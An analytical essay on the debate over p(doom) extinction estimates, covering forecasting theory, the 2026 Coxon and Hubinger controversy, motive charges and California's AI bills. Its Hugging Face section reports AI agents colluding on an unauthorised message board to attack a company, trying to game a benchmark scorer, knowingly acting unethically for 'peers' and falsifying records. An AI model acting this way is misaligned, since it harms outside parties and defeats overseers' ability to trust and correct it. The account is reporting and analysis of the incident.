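Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* makes the fullest case that a p(doom) estimate cannot be proved wrong. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have proved him wrong. The essay contrasts this with a p(doom) of 30%, which neither a good nor a bad outcome could disprove. If everything goes well, the person who gave the estimate can point to the other 70%, and if it goes badly, they can say the 30% came true.

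Likewise, neither a wet day nor a dry one would refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. But over 100 days with that forecast, it should rain on about 30. If the days are independent, the number of wet days will fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time, so 60 wet days would show that something was badly wrong with the forecasts. Such a series tests how reliable the forecaster's 30% forecasts are overall, but it can't test the forecast for any particular day. Graunt's table could similarly be right about London and still give very little information about one child.

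The author accepts this and does not object to well-calibrated superforecasters, so the criticism is narrower than the rhetorical question about 30% suggests. A probability for a single event can be respectable when it belongs to a series of forecasts that people can check, but an extinction forecast has no such series.

People who state a p(doom) sometimes say that they are only reporting a personal degree of belief and don't need a set of similar cases. In response, the author cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference-class problem affects every interpretation of probability, because even a personal belief about a one-off event depends on what kind of event the person takes it to be.

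Hájek's argument is sound, but it also applies to Graunt. A child born in London in 1662 had rich or poor parents and lived in a crowded or quiet parish, and each of these groups had its own death rate. Someone with good enough records can compare the groups and find out which one predicts best, but nobody can do that for extinction.

The author also relies on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty when they understand a situation too poorly to do so. Defenders of subjective probability reply that people can always put a number on what they believe. Cosmos Institute objects that putting a number on p(doom) only makes uncertainty look like risk, because no feedback from the world ever corrects the number.

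Knight's distinction is a good reason not to treat a 10% from a survey like a 10% from a roulette wheel, but officials still have to decide how much to spend. The author sensibly recommends funding several approaches at once, choosing cheap measures that a government can reverse, and setting thresholds for harm that people can observe. But an official who puts £100 million into such a programme, rather than £100 billion, has already judged how serious and how likely the danger is. The author concedes that individual findings about AI don't settle how to divide money between AI safety and pandemic preparation.

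The essay also rejects the claim that the risk is zero. The author attributes that figure to Andreessen and calls it "a logical impossibility", because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested. That phrase is slightly too strong, since a probability of zero breaks no rule of logic, but the reasoning applies equally to Yann LeCun's "effectively zero".

Zero is also an awkward case for the essay's main argument. A single outcome could refute only two probabilities, 0% and 100%. If being refutable were enough to make a probability respectable, Andreessen's zero would be better than Hinton's 10%. Yudkowsky's claim would also rate well, because a single superintelligence that left people alive would refute the title of his book. A good estimate also needs reasons to support it, which an easily refuted number may lack.

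### The break-in at Hugging Face

The author would prefer AI researchers to test smaller claims, such as whether a model behaves differently outside a safety test. Several such claims got an unplanned test in July 2026.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

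Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the testing organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, though the company could remove non-public information from their report.

They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could get it to accept cheating. Stealing answers was a lesser motive, because the agents had found a general way to produce answers within hours but expected the scorer to reject them. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway to help the shared effort and, more generally, their "peers". In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

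Andreessen's assurances look worst after this incident, because he had described AI as code "controlled by people", and for several days OpenAI's agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. The effect on Hugging Face would have been much the same whether or not the agents had goals in Andreessen's sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares had said that people should watch how models behave in strange, high-pressure situations, and an impossible task is one of those. They had also argued in their online supplement that a model can know what people consider right and still not do it, which fairly describes agents that called an attack unethical but joined it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly took part. One agent declined because it judged the activity malicious.

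The July attack also supports the view of Barnett and colleagues. They had written that the most plausible future risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, and one of their two examples was reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure of success but neglects the task. The attack grew out of reward hacking on a huge scale. The agents also behaved in some recognisably human ways, pressing one another to take risks for the group, and none of their reported aims resembles a plan to kill anyone.

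Other claims in the Mechanize essay were less accurate. The essay called harmful behaviour rare, which may be true across all the agents OpenAI launched but was not true of those that found the message board. It also predicted that developers would notice and correct problems. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so whatever it did about them in the following two months did not prevent the attack.

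The evidence on survival is mixed. Hinton argued that a capable agent will treat staying switched on as a step towards its goal. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, much as he would expect. But some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. Many of those agents had little to lose by stopping, because they had little working time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing.

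Nobody had suggested the attack to the agents, so it is better evidence than the shutdown test that Hinton cited. But the setting was unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so breaking into other software was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent booking flights. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

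None of this produces an extinction probability. Someone who thinks such an incident is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't should raise an estimate of 10% to about 14%, or one of 0.1% to 0.15%. Those two estimates would still be almost 100 times apart. The factor of 1.5 is also a guess, and Barnett and colleagues, who expected reward hacking anyway, would probably put it close to 1. As Cosmos Institute would point out, nobody has a model that connects cheating on a benchmark to human extinction.

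The incident's causes would be more informative than its size. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If OpenAI finds and removes the cause, then sees no such attacks from more capable models, that would support Barnett and colleagues' faith in fixing problems as they appear. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the later models had only become better at hiding their attacks. In July, more than 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained records that agents had falsified. These falsifications were small, easily noticed attempts aimed at the scorer, but people read the same transcripts. A year without detected attacks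 would therefore be much stronger evidence if investigators had records that the agents could not alter.

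## Autumn 2026: the 10% figure and the attack on those who state it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day the post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

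The 10% figure came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding that he personally put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Surveys had produced similar numbers for years, and critics had mostly disputed the surveys' methods. Now many critics focused on the people who state such numbers and what they stand to gain.

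### What Hubinger claimed

Hubinger used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and gave the number as his own. The technology site tbreak found no Anthropic forecast with the same probability. He had some support inside the company. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said people close to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they become more senior. Even if that is true, selection may explain part of it, because people who stop worrying about AI have less reason to stay in safety research until they are senior.

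Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low. According to Gaydio, he was worried about AI using its abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". A critic who replies that a chatbot can't kill anyone is therefore not disagreeing with him. His 10% depends on how likely superintelligence is within ten years and how likely it is to kill everyone if it arrives. Two people could reach 10% by putting these at 50% and 20% or at 20% and 50%, but they would want quite different evidence before changing their minds. GDN Online notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI might wipe people out.

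Newspapers soon combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reports Coxon himself warning of a 10% chance by the end of the decade. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks why anyone should pay into a pension if there is a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by the next World Cup. Hubinger had given no figure for 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, his 10% would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030.

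The number reached politicians within days. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reports that until that week many members of Congress had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent years trying to get this kind of attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) credits him with naming the date after Coxon.

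### Attacks on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology because p(doom) had become so prominent. In a new preface, they write that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears" by making them look like measurements. They want policymakers to understand that these forecasts, unlike almost all the others policymakers see, have no validated model or method behind them. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or expect AI safety advocates to stop quoting probabilities.

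In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that when a famous expert states one, readers have to trust the expert's reputation because there are no data to check. She doesn't think combining many experts' answers helps, since the individual numbers are baseless and so is the result.

She is right that readers have little besides a reputation to go on. But the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament contradicts her claim that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. On questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters both clearly beat educated members of the public, though nobody knows whether their advantage extends to predicting extinction. Shendruk's argument that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and always been wrong is weaker, because nobody would have survived to record a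 correct prediction.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that "10%" sounds like an expert estimate when it comes from someone with Hubinger's job title. Epidemiologists in the Covid debates could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but no field has a record of predicting AI extinctions, and Hubinger graduated from college in 2019. Gold, an engineer, thinks it is reasonable to warn people about AI and explain how things could go wrong, but "wildly irresponsible" to add a number without evidence.

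Gold recommends the essay "The contagion of fear" by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Cantrill recalls how his own youthful mistakes caused needless panic among less technical people, and he complains that explanations of how AI would kill everybody rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation into the future".

If Hubinger had left out the number, his warning would have been no better supported, and readers would have had to guess how worried he was. His youth is also a weak reason to dismiss the figure, since Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for about half a century, called it "not unreasonable".

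Gold has a better point about the kind of expertise involved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, similarly argued that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster happening, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses his argument. An alignment researcher may be unusually well placed to judge whether an AI system would turn against its makers. But whether it could then kill eight billion people depends on epidemiology, power grids and food supplies, and Hubinger's guess about those may be no better than a well-read outsider's. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

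Part of the alarm arose because people use numbers differently. Axios explains that in an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's 10% is not a measured failure rate, but a head of safety who said "I have no idea, so call it 10%" would not reassure passengers either, because they expect the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before anyone boards.

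Even an accurate figure might not help a government much. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Their forecast could have been accurate and still have failed to warn them about laptops. Similarly, a minister who knew that the extinction risk was exactly 10% would not know whether to start with biology laboratories, power stations or the AI companies' own servers.

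*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's promised sequel about why p(doom) is bad for AI safety itself, argues for a broader movement that does not put superintelligence at its centre. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the existing movement on more points than Shendruk or Gold does. They write that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents "taking over the entire internet" deserves study.

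They complain that talk of extinction gets attention that better-supported dangers don't. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer and the attack made a few headlines, but Coxon's resignation got far more coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the break-in didn't interest the public because hacks are always in the news and this one caused no known harm to ordinary people, whereas anyone can understand the threat of dying.

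This is the distraction objection again, and the same episode gives some evidence against it. Sanger and Volz were interviewing lawmakers about AI because of the extinction warnings when Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told them that "recent incidents like the Hugging Face hack are a real warning sign". The extinction warnings therefore brought renewed attention to the hack. The pandemic example is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Eleven panels gave governments well-supported warnings and achieved very little, so a safety movement that dropped p(doom) and kept to solid evidence might achieve just as little.

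### "I think this is becoming a panic"

Other critics focused more on the public's reaction to the number than on the number itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May and still advised him. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and he pointed out that politicians have an incentive to amplify fear before an election. He put the responsibility for safety on the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Amodei, and he argued that companies that couldn't make their products safe should step aside for people who could.

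Sacks may have conceded more than he meant to. Hubinger had just written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. By Sacks's rule, neither Anthropic nor any other company without such a plan should build a superintelligence. But Sacks also said that he thought the risks "can be managed" and that he did not want to stop.

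In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He finds it telling that Trump and Lina Khan, who agree on little else, both take this view. But Khan did not say that existing laws are enough. She wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products, and in the part Lind quotes, she adds that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

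Lind's main argument is that "AI" is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields, not one thing to regulate. This makes sense for a faulty diagnosis or a biased loan decision, where a regulator already exists. But it does not address Hubinger's worry that a system might become dangerous inside the company building it, before any hospital or bank uses it.

Existing law also works mostly after the harm is done. A court can punish a company whose product kills a hundred people, and the next company will be more careful, but nobody can sue after an extinction. Thomas Claburn of The Register, quoted in The Week, wants new laws that would "put executives in jail when their models do harm". Such laws could deter carelessness that leads to small disasters, and perhaps large ones, but only if executives believe a small disaster would come first.

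The Washington Post's editorial board called for "humility and patience". It wrote that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", and it feared that Congress would overregulate a promising technology. Humility is as good a reason to distrust a figure near zero as it is to distrust Hubinger's. Waiting carries little risk only if the danger is far away, which is itself a forecast about those machines.

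Some critics of the panic still wanted more regulation. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says that experts have no consensus that extinction is likely, and that the summer's incidents came from flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices could reduce. It urges Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially, to clarify who is liable for harm, and to pay for tests of high-risk models. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% could support all of these measures, but would probably consider them too little.

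The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, compared the warnings to earlier fears about printing, radio and television, and concluded that the danger from AI calls for "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". His examples are all false alarms. The warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol, which governments ignored for decades, could support the opposite conclusion.

### China and the cost of restraint

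One of Trump's two answers when reporters asked him about extinction was that people would stay in control. "We'll always have something to stop them," he said. "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Coxon's counterargument was that an AI system is code and could copy itself to other computers before anyone unplugged it. Neither gave evidence about what an actual system could do.

Trump's other answer was about China. Sanger and Volz report that he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, but that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the race. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needs guardrails but did not want to "lose our edge" over China. Sacks said that if American companies paused, the Chinese would "race ahead".

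This changes the subject from how likely the harm is to the downsides of restraint. Someone could believe Hubinger's 10% and still agree with Trump, if they thought that Chinese dominance would be terrible and that an American pause would not make anyone safer. Changing the estimate to 1% or 20% wouldn't affect either belief, so what critics and defenders have said about reference classes and forecasting records doesn't bear on the argument.

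The strength of rivalry with China as an argument against a halt depends on what China would do. Suppose the risk is 10% and comes equally from American and Chinese developers. An American halt would remove five percentage points if the Chinese carried on exactly as before, but nothing if they also built whatever the Americans would have built. A halt in both countries would remove all ten. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone, but a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case for an agreement between the two countries. Sanger and Volz report that Trump, with Xi Jinping due in Washington within two weeks, talked about the state dinner rather than a possible accord on AI.

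Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Bremmer writes that to the extent Chinese leaders fear AI, they fear that it could weaken the Communist Party's control of the country and that foreign spies might use it. So the two governments may not want to slow down the same things.

Trump also wrote on Truth Social that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That is plausible for weapons and surveillance, but for superintelligence it assumes that the winner could control the system, which Hubinger doubts. If nobody can control it, Americans would not benefit from building it first.

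Sanger and Volz contrast Trump's attitude with the "1 percent doctrine" that Vice President Dick Cheney developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and held that the government had to act even on a remote risk because the consequences would be so severe. By that standard, a 10% risk would be more than enough to require action. But in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, so the comparison also shows the danger of governments acting on a risk without weighing the harm that acting could do.

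### The charge of motive

Critics have questioned the motives behind the warnings since 2023. That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source developers. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting the state to adopt rules that protect an established company from its rivals.

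By the autumn of 2026, critics could also point to Anthropic's planned share offering, which Axios reports was weeks away and could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios also reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible gaffe or "fear marketing". Bremmer thought AI companies had two reasons to exaggerate. Investors will pay more for a share of a company if they believe its product is all-powerful. And a company that is struggling to finance and build enough data centres loses less from a slowdown, particularly if its competitors must slow down too. He thought the executives were exaggerating real risks, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically", rather than simply lying.

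The science writer Philip Ball is less interested in whether they were sincere. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. Ball says journalists therefore assumed that Coxon and Hubinger must know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not the probabilities.

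That may explain why a junior researcher's post had such an effect, but it is less convincing as an explanation of where the idea came from. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had no AI products to sell and were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed.

Others claimed that somebody had planned the episode. Sacks told Fox News that Coxon's warning was a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) makes the same charge, based mainly on how fast the post spread and how many prominent people shared it. Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, quotes a Washington Post report that such accusations came "with little evidence", and objects that little evidence is still some evidence. Coxon told the Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his announcement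 before he posted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have no sympathy for p(doom), but they don't believe there was a coordinated campaign. They think safety researchers were already anxious and eager to talk to the press, so they all responded at once when a newsworthy event occurred. From outside, that would look much like a coordinated campaign. To show that there was a plan, someone would need messages or payments from before 8 September.

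### Testing the charge

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing in the post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Someone running a stunt would also deny it, so what people gave up is better evidence than what they said. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested, meaning he had not yet earned the right to keep it, and he left just before a very large share offering. Joe Benton, who worked on alignment at Anthropic, had also resigned that summer.

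The earlier departures Doyle lists did not all involve the same sacrifice. Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, and gave his age as one reason. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its safety culture, but he soon had a job at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry, a choice that is hard to explain by career ambition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who isn't on Doyle's list, took the clearest financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, which OpenAI later let him keep.

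These cases are good evidence that some of the people giving the warnings believe them. They are weaker evidence of what executives believe, since the executives kept their jobs and shares. They also don't show that the warnings are correct, because people have made much larger sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Hubinger also stayed, and he presumably has a financial interest in Anthropic. But his post would be an odd way to market the company. A company might like investors to hear that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is harder to see why it would want them to hear, weeks before a share offering, that it has no plan for controlling the product. Anthropic did tell investors in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Korea Times. That filing is weak evidence either way, because companies routinely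 list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

The charge of regulatory capture only partly fits the rules that AI companies have supported. It fits Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency well, since a licence is expensive for a small company to get. Later cases fit less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments to weaken it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed another Californian bill, SB 53, which would do little to shut out start-ups because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

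OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund called Leading the Future with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the fund supports pro-AI candidates and also campaigns against people who advocate regulation. Michael Garcia, who worked at the American government's cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear about a policy they dislike, and that the policy then changes or is dropped. So the industry's influence is easier to document when it tries to prevent rules than when it tries to obtain them.

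Anthropic's conduct has no simple explanation. In the week of Hubinger's post, the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to MyJoyOnline. A company that wanted to invite regulation would have handed the model over, and so would one that took a 10% chance of extinction as seriously as Hubinger does. Later that month, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. Their calls are also ambiguous, because a general slowdown would cost the leading companies money but also make them harder to overtake.

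Critics of the warnings also have financial interests, so rejecting every opinion about AI from someone with such an interest would leave very few. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology companies. Jensen Huang, who blamed the fear on the cybersecurity industry, runs Nvidia, which sells most AI companies their chips. The Week notes in its account of the Washington Post editorial that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025.

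One group tried to deal with this by excluding anyone with ties to the industry. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president that the pace of AI development was an emergency. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, presented the letter as an answer to people who ask whether the warnings are "just hype from the AI companies" (Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). Terence Tao, who hosted Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies. Within days, almost 200 researchers had signed.

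The mathematicians had no product to sell, and they could judge for themselves that AI now works at the level of the best people in many parts of their subject. They also said it was "highly likely" to be comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons. That claim is much less certain, because a proof needs only thought and a computer can check it, while a biologist has to grow things and wait. The letter is good evidence that the companies aren't inventing AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

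A motive doesn't make a claim false. A fire-alarm salesman who says that a building is on fire may be right, and the sensible thing is to look for smoke. But motive matters more for Hubinger's number than for a measurement, because people can't check the number and have to rely on his judgement. If a reader decides that he would have said "more than 10%" whatever the evidence was, they learn nothing about the risk from his statement. They should then go back to the probability they had before they read it, whether that was 0.1% or 30%, rather than treat his motive as evidence that the risk is low.

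### Gowers tries to work it out

Jacob Tsimerman, the previous summer's Fields medallist, had left mathematical research for AI safety. He invited Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, to advise a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always worried more about climate change.

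Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the usual replies, then come the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own reasons for doubting the risk came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main argument started from the point that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never came out, and he suspects this was partly because he had offered Yudkowsky nothing new.

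He also describes a non-financial motive for preferring a low number, which critics of the warnings seldom mention. He had avoided reading about extinction risk because he was afraid of being persuaded. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he would have to ask himself whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

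Gowers doesn't offer a number of his own, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. But he calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, as in a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000. The calculation replaces a guess about p(doom) with a guess about how much good a few mathematicians can do.

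Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that his own argument doesn't need such a philosophical notion of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

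Alexander rebuts the claim that machines can't surpass people, but not Pinker's point about experiments. However clever an AI system is, it would have to test a new virus before relying on it. Tests take time and equipment and leave traces, which gives people a chance to notice. How likely they are to notice depends on how much of the work the system could do by simulation, and on whether anyone is monitoring the laboratories it would pay to do the rest.

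## 2024 to 2026: what laws and official texts took from the objections

Officials may repeat an objection to the extinction figures, an official text may adopt it, or it may help change an outcome, such as whether a bill becomes law. The last of these is the hardest to establish, because a governor who vetoes a bill has usually heard from lobbyists and party colleagues as well as from critics of p(doom). Most of the evidence comes from American states. According to Sanger and Volz, Congress had done little by September 2026 beyond holding hearings on AI's possible consequences.

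### Lofgren's letter and Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047 was the first big test. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to check whether the models could cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. They would also have had to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down any model in their possession.

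On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She combined the distraction objection with the complaint about missing evidence, but didn't mention any extinction probability.

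Lofgren cited a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models to support her claim that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties. Kapoor and Narayanan had published their essay against extinction probabilities only weeks before her letter. An official text had therefore cited a leading critic's work, though Lofgren used his research on open models and not his argument about reference classes. Much of her letter was about other problems. She thought that the technical standards behind the bill did not exist yet, that developers would stop releasing open models, and that companies might leave California.

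CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, publicised the letter two days later (CalChamber, 2024). On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress repeated the complaint about "hypothetical existential risks" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, complained that some opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. He wrote that Terminator scenarios, whatever people thought of them, were "not the focus of this legislation". He was worried about new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electricity grid or the banks, harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". He answered the charge of distraction by listing nine other bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising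 and discrimination. He added that a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's other AI bills.

The list is a good answer to Lofgren, because a legislature that votes on bills one at a time can pass one about biological weapons and another about deepfakes in the same week. But Wiener's remark about existential risk matters more here, because he was the bill's sponsor and was leaving extinction out of his case for it seven weeks before the governor decided. Completely discrediting the 10% figure would not have weakened his argument.

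Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

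Of the objections, he came closest to adopting the demand for evidence. His message and Lofgren's letter share the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", which suggests that someone in his office had read the letter closely. But he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a study of where its abilities are heading. That is a weaker demand than proof that advanced models have already caused mass casualties.

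Newsom made less use of the distraction objection. He mentioned signing over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month, but he did not claim that SB 1047 drew attention away from them. He never mentioned extinction or its probability, but he rejected the idea that the danger was imaginary. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, and he said he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". This put him closer to Tokson, who had argued two weeks earlier for acting under uncertainty.

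Newsom's complaint about small models also suggests that he didn't think the risk was negligible, because it implies that the bill would have protected people too little. His concern for California's economy is easier to document. He began by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Roll Call reports that the bill's opponents ranged from Google to Mozilla, which makes open-source software. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, opens by warning about innovation, investment and America's technological lead, rather than with the request for a "testable hypothesis" that the investment firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had made in 2023.

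### What California passed a year later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating the most advanced models. They published it in June 2025. The first-named author was Bommasani, whose group had earlier called for a high standard of evidence. Like Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Bommasani and his coauthors wanted policymakers to concentrate on AI's marginal risk, in their case the risk it adds beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines.

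Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in an analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that some critics thought the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. They replied by quoting the International AI Safety Report, which warns that rules based on limited evidence might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

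Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

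- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

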